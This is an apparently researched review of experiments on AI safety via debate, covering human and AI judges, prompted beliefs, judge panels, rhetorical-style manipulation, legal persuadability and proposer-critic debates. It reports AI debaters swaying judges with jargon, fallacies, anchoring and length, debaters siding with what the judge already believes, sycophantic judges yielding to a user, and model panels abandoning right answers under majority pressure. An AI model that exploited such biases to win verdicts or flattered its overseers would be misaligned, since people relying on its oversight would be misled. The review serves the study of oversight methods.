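Debate might correct beliefs by making people attend to evidence they would otherwise skip. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested this with an eye tracker in *Argumentative Experience*. Participants explored eight controversial social topics, four by reading a debate between several AI-generated characters with different views and four by reading search results for and against. They reported their opinion and confidence before and after each topic.

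The debates did not draw more attention to opposing views than the search results did, and did not move participants away from their prior beliefs. Participants who knew more about a topic paid less attention to opposing views in the debates, and some felt the longer rounds had little content. The one benefit was for people with a strong general tendency to seek agreement. They usually looked less at the opposing side, but this effect was weaker when they read debates.

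People in both conditions saw both sides, and presenting the sides as an argument added little, as in the earlier experiments with quotations. However, the topics had no correct answers, so unchanged opinions don't count as errors, and the characters were not competing to persuade a judge.

### AI judges that knew the answers, and AI judges told what to believe

Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to eight AI models. Each model judged them with no belief in its prompt, then with a true general belief, and then with a false one. The table shows their accuracy before and after the debate.

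| AI judge | No belief in prompt | True belief | False belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% → 90.4% | 86.4% → 99.5% | 16.7% → 5.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% → 96.0% | 99.0% → 100% | 6.1% → 7.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% → 91.3% | 97.0% → 100% | 3.5% → 20.2% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% → 84.9% | 89.9% → 95.0% | 17.7% → 26.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 79.0% | 91.4% → 93.4% | 13.1% → 8.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.4% → 62.8% | 81.0% → 70.0% | 25.2% → 32.5% |
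| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.2% → 58.6% | 81.5% → 74.1% | 44.7% → 13.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% → 47.5% | 77.0% → 62.0% | 11.3% → 17.5% |

Without a belief in the prompt, only two models' accuracy changed significantly in the statistical sense with debate. GPT-5.2's rose (p = 0.044), and that of Gemma, one of three small models with openly available weights, fell. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy also fell with debate, but the change was borderline (p = 0.068). It fell slightly further with consultancy, from 84.4% to 76.6% (p = 0.041), though its final accuracy did not differ significantly between the two methods.

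The larger models' training data probably included most of these facts, so the debaters could teach them little but could still mislead them. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies missing information, as it did for the AI judges of hidden-text debates. Experiments on code and logic problems, where the judge also sees everything the debaters see, have had similarly mixed results.

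The small models also strongly favoured the argument they read first. Llama was right 83.3% of the time when the honest debater's argument came first and 42.4% when it came second. Gemma's figures were 67.7% and 27.3%. Llama was more accurate than before the debate when the honest argument came first, so its average drop in accuracy came entirely from debates where the honest argument came second.

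### Is a belief in a prompt like a person's belief?

AI judges with a false belief seem much harder to correct than human judges. After debate, human judges who started with a false belief were right 44.4% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 4 was right only 8.1% of the time, less often than before the debate. Consultancy corrected the model more often, raising its accuracy from 11% to 21%, but the same tendency to follow the consultant lowered its accuracy from 92% to 75% when its belief was true.

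These figures are a poor comparison of how people and models change their minds. Without the prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the right answer about 85% of the time. The prompt asked it to act as if it believed something else, without removing that knowledge. The judge's instructions also conflicted. They required it to respond "authentically from this perspective" and set aside its general knowledge, but allowed it to revise its belief if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that kept the false belief may have been faithfully following the first instruction. Carro and colleagues acknowledge this problem.

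Before the debate, the AI judges' specific answers also matched the general belief assigned in their prompt 87% of the time, while people's answers matched their own general belief only 67% of the time. For example, a person can be wrong about supersonic aircraft in general and still remember something about Concorde. Prompted judges were also more confident in answers that fitted the assigned belief, whether or not those answers were right. So when the assigned belief was false, their confidence was a misleading guide to accuracy, unlike people's.

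Small changes in wording can alter how easily a model gives up a belief it already holds. In *The Effect of Belief Boxes and Open-mindedness on Persuasion*, Bilgin, Sami and colleagues (2025) put beliefs into prompts, each with a strength from 1 to 5, and told the models how open-minded to be. Models told to be more open-minded changed their beliefs more often after reading a counterargument. In a set of ethics cases, this happened whether the counterargument had won or lost an earlier human debate. The instructions therefore controlled how readily the models yielded rather than how well they judged.

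Rahman and colleagues tried to make GPT-4o imitate their human judges by giving it each judge's age, education, politics and COVID-19 beliefs. With these profiles, GPT-4o was right 77.3% of the time after debate, or 78.5% when the debaters also knew the profile. Without a profile, it was right 69.8% of the time, about the same as the human judges. It is odd that giving a model the beliefs of sceptics and believers should make it more accurate than either group. The profiles also did not make its debate verdicts more human. GPT-4o agreed with the human judges 67.9% of the time without profiles and 66.1% with them. In consultancy, agreement rose from 52.2% without profiles to 64.7% with them.

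Similar methods thus raised accuracy in one study and brought it close to 50% in the other. Researchers can use prompted beliefs to test whether a debate can overcome an instruction, and to balance an experiment so that half the judges start out wrong. The human results are better evidence of how a biased person would judge.

In both studies, the debaters who faced human judges did not know what those judges believed. Debaters who knew might exploit those beliefs. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* reports that models that could choose a side tended to take the one the judge already favoured.

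### Voting and discussion among people

Carro and colleagues also tested whether several judges could correct each other's beliefs. To simulate voting, they formed 72 groups of three people who had read the same debate but never met. Majority votes were right in 43.1% of the groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. When each vote counted in proportion to the judge's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3% (p = 0.028), the best result of any method they tried with people. After the debate, weighted votes were right in only two more groups than simple majority votes, so the advantage of weighting may be due to chance.

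The rise of almost 20 points overstates the effect of voting, since the 216 people in these groups improved by 13 points as individuals. As in the jury calculation, majority voting made the groups look worse while most members were wrong and better once most were right. Even with weighting, only 44.4% of the groups in which most members held a false general belief reached the right answer after the debate, compared with 86.1% of the groups in which most members held a true one.

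Discussing a debate did not measurably improve judges' accuracy, though their confidence rose. In one experiment, 127 people read a debate, gave a verdict, and then discussed the debate online in small groups for three to ten minutes, with a neutral coordinator. Their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% after the debate and was 62.2% after the discussion, a difference of one person, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. In another experiment, 105 people each discussed the debate with two AI judges that took opposite sides. Three more people were right after the discussion than before it, and average confidence again rose by five points.

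These results favour collecting votes before anyone talks. However, the discussions were short, and all the participants had read the same arguments. A longer discussion might help if the members had different information.

### Panels of AI judges

Panels of Claude Sonnet 4 copies were worse at discussion than people. Carro and colleagues gave some copies a true belief and the others a false one, with one more copy on one side than the other, and had them discuss the debate for three rounds. In three-judge panels, copies in the minority changed their answer 25.1% of the time, compared with 8.2% for the majority. When the panel had to agree, 53.8% of those in the minority switched to the majority's answer, and accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0% over the discussion. Most of the drop came from panels where the majority began with a true belief; their accuracy fell from 92.6% to 81.9%.

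The copies were yielding to the majority, even when they were right. Copies in the minority that held a true belief abandoned the right answer 25.8% of the time, while those that held a false belief adopted it 17.7% of the time. The difference was not significant, but it gives no sign that truth has an advantage in such a discussion. Bilgin and colleagues also found that models yielded when other models outnumbered them, and that how much they yielded depended on the size of the opposing group.

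In other settings, models rarely change their answers. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) reports that models discussing a question together kept their original option 92.2% to 96.6% of the time. When the experimenters forced one model to disagree, the others changed their option in 7.7% of cases, only slightly more than the 6.4% in ordinary discussions. A panel's verdict after discussion may therefore differ little from a vote taken beforehand.

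Mixed panels did better than all-Claude panels. Carro and colleagues drew the mixed panels from five models (GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash) and gave each judge a demographic profile as well as a belief. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% (p = 0.006) in mixed panels of seven judges, while in panels of seven Claudes it went from 50.9% to 48.1%. Minority members of the mixed panels gave up a wrong answer 27.8% of the time and a right one 11.1% of the time, the reverse of the pattern in the all-Claude panels.

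Fewer shared mistakes may explain this result, but so could the choice of models in the mixed panels. These panels were more accurate than the Claude panels before the debate, and they included Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, which had corrected false beliefs more often than Claude when judging alone. The demographic profiles may also have contributed. To separate these effects, Carro and colleagues would have needed uniform panels of each of the other models. They also didn't test voting in mixed panels, although voting had worked better than discussion everywhere else.

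## Changing the style of argument while the facts stay fixed

Persuasive debaters often have better evidence too, so measuring the effect of style alone requires changing how one side argues while keeping the facts fixed. Gefei Liu and colleagues at Brown University did this with 369 people in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, published in October 2026. The altered style moved verdicts an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it.

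### Four mysteries and 68 debates

Liu and colleagues used four short detective stories with known solutions. In "The Diamond Necklace", a hostess leaves a necklace on her bed during a party and a guest steals it. One AI debater accused the real thief, Fiona Duncan, whose pointed heels leave dents in the carpet. The other accused Colonel Barrow, whose baggy suit has large pockets. Both debaters could read the whole story and had instructions not to invent facts, while the judges saw only the debate.

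Each side spoke three times, first to recount the facts, then to make its accusation and then to rebut the other side's. For each story, the researchers made one unaltered debate and 16 altered versions, in which they rewrote one side's accusation and rebuttal to exploit a bias. The four styles were anchoring (treating a fact from the opening as the reference point for everything else), fallacious reasoning, jargon and extra length. They applied each style twice to each side, so the altered side was right in half of the altered debates.

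Participants came from Prolific. Each judged one debate and earned a 50-cent bonus for picking the side that accused the real culprit. The software made them open the six speeches in order and spend a minimum of 61 to 83 seconds on them, depending on the debate. Of the 400 people who finished, the researchers excluded two who failed a question about the story and 29 who read faster than 400 words a minute. Their preregistered plan did not include a reading-speed limit.

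### How the regression gives 8.6 points

The side that spoke first was always side A. Liu and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, which predicts the probability p that a judge picks side A:

log(p / (1 − p)) = 0.448 + 0.366X

X is 1 if side A has the altered style, −1 if side B has it and 0 if neither does. The intercept, 0.448, is positive because judges tended to favour side A anyway. The slope, 0.366, measures the pull of the altered style. Solving for p gives:

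Side A altered: p = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.814)) ≈ 69.3%

Side B altered: p = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.082)) ≈ 52.0%

Altering one side's style shifts the result towards that side by an average of 8.6 points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2, p = 0.002). Moving the style from one side to the other therefore changes the result by about 17 points.

In the published counts, judges were right about 60% of the time when the altered side was telling the truth and about 43% when it wasn't. These effects cancelled out, so accuracy was 51% in both altered and unaltered debates. They would not cancel out if only dishonest debaters used the style.

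The regression assumes that the style helps both sides equally, and the unaltered debates fit this assumption poorly:

| Debate | Judges | Chose side A | Regression's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 72 | 70.8% | 61.0% |
| Side A altered | 148 | 66.9% | 69.3% |
| Side B altered | 149 | 49.7% | 52.0% |

Altering side B's style raised its share of verdicts from 29% in the unaltered debates to 50%. Altering side A's style did not help it. Its share fell by four points, though that could easily be chance. The regression's overall misfit is borderline (p ≈ 0.06). Only 72 people judged the unaltered debates, and there was only one such debate per story, so judges may have favoured side A unusually strongly in those debates. If they did not, the style helped only the side that was behind.

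None of the four styles had a statistically significant effect on its own. The estimated shifts ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length, but each estimate is based on only about 75 judges of altered debates. The differences between the styles could easily be due to chance, so the experiment can't show which one has the largest effect.

### What changed besides the style

The longer speeches contained a second reason for the accusation, with its own supporting facts. A judge who found the longer speeches more convincing may have been responding to the added evidence instead of the length. The main result would probably hold without this condition, because the other three shifts average nearly eight points and, by a rough calculation, would still be significant together (p ≈ 0.02).

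The screening of the debates is a more serious problem. Six AI models judged every altered debate, and Liu and colleagues kept it only if at least one model switched towards the altered side and none switched away. Otherwise they generated the debate again. The 8.6-point effect therefore comes from rewritten speeches that had already swayed at least one AI model, and an average speech in these styles would probably have a smaller effect. This selection is not unrealistic, though, because a debater in training would also keep what works.

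However, the screening also makes it hard to attribute the effect to style. Two versions of the same speech differ in many small ways, and repeated attempts may have produced one that was clearer or better organised. The experiment lacked a control set of plain rewrites that had passed the same screening. If those rewrites had also moved human judges by eight points, jargon and fallacies would not explain the shift.

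The opponent also couldn't object to the style, because the researchers left its speeches unchanged from the original debate. Nobody pointed out that an impressive term meant nothing or that a conclusion didn't follow. Liu and colleagues conclude that presentation can sway judges even when the other side has a chance to respond, but in their debates the other side responded only to the substance of the accusation. The experiment therefore shows what happens when nobody exposes such tricks.

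In every altered debate, only one side used the style. When a model trains against a copy of itself, both sides would presumably learn whatever wins, and their effects on the judge might cancel out. The judge could still become less accurate if the tricks replaced evidence. Debates in which both sides used the style would have tested this.

The study had no condition in which people answered without a debate, so the gain from debate is unknown. Accuracy after the unaltered debates was 51%, about what guessing would give. People given only the suspects' names and a summary of the case might have done just as well, or they might have done worse, because the researchers had deliberately picked as the false culprit the innocent person whom readers of a mystery website suspected most.

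### Noticing the style

After their verdict, judges were asked whether either side had argued in a biased way. In the altered debates, 55% said they had noticed bias, compared with 49% in the unaltered ones. Only 30% of judges of altered debates correctly named the altered side, and 11% also identified the style.

Judges who identified the side whose style had been altered chose it 48% of the time, while the others chose it 63% of the time (p = 0.014). Spotting the style seems to have made the first group resist it, but they were no more accurate (52% against 51%). This is expected when the altered side is right half the time, because distrusting it then causes as many mistakes as it corrects. If dishonest debaters used such tricks more than honest ones, the same distrust would improve accuracy.

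The order of the questions could also explain the gap. Judges said which side was biased only after choosing a winner, and people may be more likely to see bias in a side they have just rejected. That would produce the same gap even if no judge had noticed the style in time to resist it. Asking half of the judges about bias before the verdict would help separate the two explanations, although the question itself might make them more wary.

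Judges seldom mentioned style when explaining their verdicts. Of 194 written explanations from altered debates, 13 alluded to bias and another 19 mentioned a flaw in the reasoning. The 8% of wrong verdicts that Michael and colleagues attributed to rhetoric may therefore be an undercount.

### Experience, confidence and the evidence judges used

Judges rated their experience judging and taking part in debates, and their familiarity with mysteries and with the style used in their debate. Neither experience nor familiarity reliably made them more accurate or protected them from the altered style. Judges who said they knew mysteries well were right 42% of the time, compared with 58% for those who knew them least. That difference barely reached significance (p = 0.048), and one such result is unsurprising among so many comparisons.

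This is weak evidence that expertise doesn't help. Familiarity with the style had no measurable effect on the odds of following it, but the data are also consistent with those odds halving or doubling between the lowest and highest of the seven ratings. The judges supplied all the ratings themselves, and someone who enjoys mysteries or has once judged a school debate may have no skill at weighing evidence. The Brown participants also had only one short practice round, unlike the two researchers who were the best judges in Michael and colleagues' experiment.

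High confidence did not indicate accuracy either. The 107 most confident judges were right less than half the time, and the others did little better. More confident judges were slightly more likely to have followed the altered side (p = 0.048). Confidence was far more informative in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, where judges had weeks of practice and verified quotations.

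The kind of evidence judges relied on seemed to matter more. Those who explained their verdict mainly by physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who gave other reasons. Most of this gap comes from the necklace story, where 29 of the 34 judges who cited physical evidence were right, compared with four of the other 16. Many of those 16 thought the colonel's large pockets had given him an opportunity and overlooked the marks left by Fiona's heels. In the story about a missing quarterback, judges who cited physical evidence did slightly worse than the rest. Judges therefore probably benefit from looking for the fact that distinguishes the two suspects, which happened to be physical in the necklace story.

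Even relying on physical evidence did not protect judges from the altered style. Judges who did so sided with the debater whose style was altered 69% of the time, about as often as those who relied on opportunity. Both sides could cite physical evidence, so a judge might attend to it and still prefer the more persuasively worded version.

### Is it better to speak first?

Judges were right 63% of the time when the honest debater spoke first and 41% when the honest debater spoke second. In the unaltered debates, the figures were 75% and 32%. Liu and colleagues describe this as a substantial effect of speaking order, but their balanced design doesn't rule out confounding, although they say it does. The honest debater always spoke first in two stories and always spoke second in the other two, so differences between the stories could also explain the gap.

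The table below compares the four stories. The human accuracy figures cover only the judges who explained their verdicts. The website figures come from readers of the full story and show the culprit's share of the guilty votes cast against the two suspects.

| Story | Honest debater spoke | Human judges right | AI judges right, unaltered debate | Culprit's share of website votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
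| Missing quarterback | First | 72% | 3 of 6 | 84% |
| Diamond necklace | First | 66% | 2 of 6 | 53% |
| Leprechaun's trophy | Second | 51% | 5 of 6 | 86% |
| Missing briefcase | Second | 29% | 3 of 6 | 58% |

Accuracy on the last two stories differs by 22 points, as much as the supposed effect of order, even though both used the same order. If order made no difference and some debates were just easier, there would still be a one-in-six chance that the two easiest both had the honest debater first. The published p-value of less than 0.001 treats the judges as hundreds of independent tests of speaking order, but there were only four stories to compare.

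The other two columns give some support to a real first-speaker advantage, since neither the website's readers nor the AI judges found the first two stories easier overall. But the readers had the full text, so their task differed from judging a debate about it. The AI judges may also have had a bias of their own, because they chose side B in 15 of their 24 verdicts on unaltered debates.

The side's name could also matter, because the first speaker was always called side A. *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation* (2024) reports that AI judges can favour a side because of its label as well as its position. The obvious test is to give different people the same story with the sides reversed. *When Order Matters* (2026) uses this kind of control for AI agents that debate in sequence, reversing their order while keeping the models, questions and rules the same. But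 those agents reach an answer themselves, so the experiment tests how they influence each other, not how a separate judge reads them.

In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), an AI judge seemed to favour the second speaker. Four models debated 145 questions without correct answers, mostly moral dilemmas, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge. The second speaker could read the first one's latest argument before replying, and had the last word. Each of the six pairs of models held 290 debates, so with no bias the second speaker should have won about 145. The second speaker won significantly more than that in five of the six pairs.

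The second speaker in this format has the advantage of an extra chance to attack. But in the Brown debates, each rebuttal answered a preset summary of the other side's accusation, so going second brought no new information. The two results therefore don't contradict each other, and neither supports a general rule about whether speaking first or second is better.

The way the debaters got their positions also complicates the results. The first speaker chose which answer to defend after reading a description of the judge, which the researchers had written to conflict with that model's own beliefs, and the opponent got the other answer. First speakers often switched sides to suit the description, so they were often defending an answer they didn't favour. The real judge, however, had instructions to be objective and did not play the character described.

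Having to argue against their own beliefs was a handicap for models, because it made them less persuasive. The judge also tended to favor the same answer across debates on a question, choosing it about 86% of the time on average. Some of the second speaker's advantage may therefore have come from having the answer the judge preferred. Having the debaters write simultaneously avoids both problems, because an experimenter can then show the same arguments in either order.

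### Better advocates before AI judges

Courts face a similar problem when one side has a better lawyer. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models as Legal Decision Tools* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) tested how much this would matter if AI models decided cases. It used 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which the human judges had disagreed. Four AI models wrote arguments for both sides. Twenty AI judges, some of them the same model with different reasoning settings, then read the facts and one argument from each side, with no rebuttals.

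Each advocate argued for either side equally often, so a judge who ignored the quality of the arguments would let every advocate win about half the time. If one advocate wins m₁ of n cases against another and loses m₂, the judge's persuadability for that pair is:

|m₁ − m₂| / 2n

The score is how far an advocate's win rate is from 50%, so an advocate who wins 75 of 100 cases gives a score of 0.25. Averaged over all pairs of advocates, the stronger one won between 58% and about 70% of the time, depending on the judge. In the most unequal pairing, it won between 63% and just over 90% of the time.

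These wins are not necessarily mistakes. The experienced judges who first heard the cases had disagreed, so there was no agreed correct answer, and judges should be open to good arguments. According to Scottish Legal News' *Study: AI judges risk being too persuadable* (2026), the researchers were concerned that AI judges could favour whoever had better lawyers or better AI tools. The risk is smaller in AI debate when copies of one model argue both sides.

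Suttle and Lillis also tried to separate legal content from presentation. They gave some advocates a summary of the arguments from the real case. If weak advocates lose because they miss the best legal points, the summary should help them. With the summary, GPT-4o, the weakest advocate, won 56% to 68% of its cases against a copy of itself without it, depending on the judge. GPT-5.1, the strongest, won only 51% to 59%. Content explains part of the difference between advocates, but the summary did not significantly reduce any judge's overall persuadability.

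The AI judges' preferences also differed from those of people with legal training. Two law graduates compared 180 pairs of arguments and agreed on only 100, little better than chance. Both rated GPT-5.1 highest overall, as the AI judges did, but neither rated GPT-4o lowest. A debater who learns to please an AI judge may therefore learn habits that wouldn't impress a person.

### Judges who resist persuasion for the wrong reason

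A judge may seem hard to persuade because it has a firm view of the case, or because it can't tell a good argument from a bad one. Suttle and Lillis distinguished these possibilities with two further tests. In one, they reversed the order of the parties and their arguments. In the other, they asked the judge to decide without any arguments, then gave it a single argument for the opposite verdict.

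| AI judge | Stronger advocate's average win rate | Verdict changed when order reversed | Verdict changed by one-sided argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 59% | 58% | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, more reasoning | 60% | 18% | 11% |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 61% | 17% | 17% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, more reasoning | 61% | 11% | 7% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning | 70% | 26% | 93% |

(For the last two columns, the researchers replaced Gemini 3 Pro with Gemini 3.1 Pro.)

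By the first measure, GPT-5-nano seems as independent as the much larger models, but reversing the order changed most of its verdicts, and a single argument usually persuaded it. It resisted skilled advocates mostly because it could not recognise them. The three large models' verdicts were stable in all of these tests. Qwen3-32B could tell which advocate was better, but usually sided with the argument it was given when it saw only one side.

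Reading order did not bias the AI judges in a consistent direction. Three significantly favoured the party they read first and five the party they read second, while the other 12 had no significant preference. A judge without an overall preference may still change individual verdicts when the order changes, as GPT-5-nano did.

Some of these verdict changes would have happened anyway, because a model can give different answers to the same prompt. Without any arguments, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its usual verdict 97% of the time, so two attempts would disagree in at most about 6% of cases. Reversing the order changed 18% of its verdicts, which suggests a real effect. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave its usual verdict 92% of the time, so up to 15% of pairs could disagree by chance, and reversing the order changed only 11%. Measuring the effect properly would have required running the original order twice with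 the arguments included.

Claude Sonnet 4.5's resistance also depended on how it received the argument. It changed 11% of its verdicts when it saw only an argument for the other side, but 55% when it first saw its own verdict and a user then argued against it. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, and suggest that it mostly disappears when two parties argue because there is no single user to please. An opponent may therefore protect such a judge even without exposing any false claims.

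## Weaker AI models as judges when nothing is hidden

In hidden-text debates, the debaters help the judge by quoting text the judge can't see. When the judge sees everything the debaters see, the debaters can help only by reasoning better. *Inference only debate experiments using math problems* calls the first situation an information gap and the second a reasoning gap. The reasoning gap is closer to the problem debate is supposed to solve, since a person supervising a much more capable AI may have all the relevant documents and still not understand them.

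Kenton and colleagues ran the first broad test of debate and consultancy in 2024. They used 128 questions from each of nine sets and reduced each question to a choice between two answers. Gemini Pro 1.5 served as the debaters and consultants. The judges were Gemini Pro 1.5 and three weaker models: Gemini Pro 1.0, GPT-3.5 and Gemma 7B, which was the weakest.

| Type of task | Questions | Judge accuracy with debate, compared with direct answering |
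|---|---|---|
| Hidden text (stories, encyclopedia articles, experts' explanations) | 384 | Higher for three judges, no better for Gemma 7B |
| Nothing hidden (general knowledge, science, school maths, logic, common misconceptions) | 640 | Higher for GPT-3.5 (p = 0.037), no clear difference for Gemini Pro 1.0 (p = 0.1), lower for Gemini Pro 1.5 and Gemma 7B |
| Nothing hidden, with pictures | 128 | No clear difference for Gemini Pro 1.5 (p = 0.11), the only judge that could see pictures |

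Debate beat assigned-side consultancy on all three types of task. It clearly beat direct answering only on tasks where a text was hidden from the judges, and the judges did better still when they could read the text themselves.

Kenton and colleagues thought Gemma 7B was too weak to benefit much from a debate, and Gemini Pro 1.5 was as capable as the debaters, so it could gain little. The results for GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 are therefore the informative ones, and they suggest a small benefit or none. GPT-3.5's improvement is one of four comparisons on the tasks where nothing was hidden, and it would not be statistically significant after correcting for that number of tests. Judge accuracy rose with the debaters' skill at persuasion on the hidden-text tasks, but showed no clear trend on the others.

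### Mistakes the judge made alone

Kenton and colleagues read 24 debates that Gemini Pro 1.5 had misjudged, all on tasks with nothing hidden. Twelve were about logic problems, which ask whether a conclusion follows from a list of statements. In 11 of them, the judge itself had made the logical error, and the losing debater had often identified the flaw in the other side's argument. By contrast, when people misjudged hidden-text debates, the most common cause was that the honest debater had overlooked or badly chosen the evidence.

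The other 12 were about common misconceptions. In six, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater used a reading that suited its answer. The honest debater argued badly in two, and the judge was inattentive in another two. In one of the last two, the judge made a logical error, and the other could not be settled without outside information.

When Kenton and colleagues told judges to think step by step before giving a verdict, accuracy fell or stayed about the same. They suspected that weaker judges were following their own reasoning and ignoring better reasoning from the debaters. Giving judges six worked examples made no clear difference, and neither did cutting the debate from three rounds to one.

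### Letting the AI choose its side

An AI that has to defend a wrong answer may argue badly. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* (Rein, 2024) describes a project in which people who couldn't program judged arguments about what a piece of code would output. The researchers dropped the project after two pilots, mainly because models such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus would not argue competently for wrong answers to easy questions.

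Kenton and colleagues therefore also looked at what happens when the AI chooses which answer to argue for. In open consultancy, the consultant argues for the answer it would give if asked directly. In open debate, one debater does the same and its opponent argues for the other answer. For this comparison, they reused the existing sessions in which the assigned answer matched Gemini Pro 1.5's direct answer.

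In open consultancy, judges accepted the consultant's answer about as often when it was wrong as when it was right. In open debate, they were somewhat less likely to accept a right answer and much less likely to accept a wrong one. Overall accuracy was about the same under both methods when nothing was hidden, but higher in open consultancy when a text was hidden.

Equal accuracy can conceal a large difference in what the AI would learn from the verdicts. Suppose, with invented figures, that an AI chooses the right answer 80% of the time. In consultancy, the judge accepts 90% of its answers, right or wrong. In debate, the judge accepts 80% of the right ones and 50% of the wrong ones. The judge's accuracy is then:

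Consultancy: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%

Debate: 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 74%

Training on the consultancy verdicts would reward 90% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 50% for the debate verdicts. So open debate may be the better training method even where it doesn't make the judge more accurate.

### A proposer and a critic

In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako reported mostly negative results from debates in which both sides chose their positions. Debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions, and judges who saw only the proposed answers did at least as well as judges who saw a debate or a consultancy. When both debaters were wrong, judges tended to endorse a plausible argument.

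Some of the errors were in the answer key. On one set of coding tasks, judges accepted 90% of the solutions marked wrong after a debate, compared with 30% when they saw only the solution. One of these tasks asked for a series of dates that included both the first and the last day, so 1 to 10 January should give ten dates, but the automatic test expected nine. Both debaters wrote programs that gave ten, the judge approved, and the test failed them. Elasky and colleagues later had AI models review all 1,140 tasks in the set, and the models flagged problems in 646.

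For their main experiment, published in May 2026, Elasky and colleagues switched to 976 programming-contest problems, which had more reliable tests, and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it exactly to a new grid.

In each debate, one model, the proposer, wrote a solution, and a copy of the same model, the critic, said whether it agreed. Both then made two rounds of speeches, and a weaker model decided whether the solution was right. Both sides won if the solution was right and the critic had agreed. The baseline was open consultancy, in which the proposer defended its own solution without a critic. Neither method required a model to argue for a falsehood.

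### Why accuracy would flatter an agreeable judge

Macro-F1, the average of a score for right solutions and a score for wrong ones, keeps a judge from doing well by approving everything. For each group, the score is:

F1 = 2c / (2c + e)

Here c is the number of solutions in that group that the judge classified correctly, and e is the judge's total number of errors in both groups. The table uses the results for Qwen3.5-35B judging programs written by a larger model, Qwen3.5-122B. The results are scaled to 1,000 solutions, of which 737 were right and 263 were wrong.

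| Judge | Right solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Accuracy | F1, right solutions | F1, wrong solutions | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 737 | 263 | 73.7% | 0.85 | 0 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3.5-35B after consultancy | 702 | 160 | 80.5% | 0.88 | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3.5-35B after debate | 703 | 87 | 87.9% | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.83 |

The judge that approves everything is only seven points behind the judge that has heard a consultant in accuracy, but 27 points behind in macro-F1. The gain from debate also looks bigger in macro-F1, at 14 points compared with about seven in accuracy.

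### Gains in three pairings out of five

Elasky and colleagues tested five pairs of models. The accuracy figures below follow from their published error rates, and the last column gives the gain in macro-F1 with its 95% confidence interval.

| Debater and judge | Task | Solved alone by debater / judge | Accuracy, consultancy → debate | Gain in macro-F1, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% / 28.8% | 69.7% → 80.7% | 15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) |
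| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% / 12.5% | 80.8% → 91.7% | 14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% / 65.2% | 80.5% → 87.9% | 14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% / 59.0% | 81.9% → 83.1% | 1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% / 52.0% | 76.4% → 77.6% | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) |

Where debate helped, it mostly stopped judges from accepting wrong solutions. When Opus 4.5 judged the puzzles from the solution alone, it rejected right solutions in 21.0% of its verdicts and accepted wrong ones in 16.0%. With a consultant's explanation, it rejected right solutions in only 2.5% but accepted wrong ones in 27.7%. With a critic, it accepted wrong solutions in 18.5% and rejected almost no right ones.

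A second consultant did not have this effect. Elasky and colleagues tried two independent consultants on the coding problems, each defending its own solution. Qwen3.5-35B's score hardly changed, and Qwen3-4B's fell by 5.6 points.

The 14-point gain from debate over consultancy on code depends partly on how the researchers instructed the judge. They originally told it to distrust the proposer's defence and trace the program for itself. When they removed these instructions, Qwen3.5-35B's score rose from 0.69 to 0.77 after consultancy but only from 0.83 to 0.85 after debate, so the gain shrank to 7.3 points. They say the sceptical instructions had made the judge overrule correct proposers. In one debate, for example, the proposer and critic both correctly approved a program, but the judge rejected it for a bug that a line of the code already prevented. However, the judge rejected correct solutions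 in only 3.5% of consultancy verdicts, and eliminating all of these errors would have raised the score only to about 0.73. The new instructions must also have made the judge better at catching wrong solutions, but nobody has explained why.

The gain from debate was even smaller with a stronger judge. With the original instructions, Qwen3.5-122B judging copies of itself scored 0.81 after consultancy and 0.84 after debate. Debate raised the weaker judge's score slightly above what the stronger judge scored without debate, but it helped little when the judge could already assess the solution.

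### A critic worth hearing and a judge who checks

Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps under two conditions. The critic must be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. To measure checking, they had Claude Opus read transcripts that ended in a correct verdict and record whether the judge had done any work of its own, such as tracing the program. The macro-F1 scores in the table are calculated from their error counts.

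| Debater and judge | Critic's macro-F1 | Judge's macro-F1 from the solution alone | Judge checked, consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 100% → 100% |
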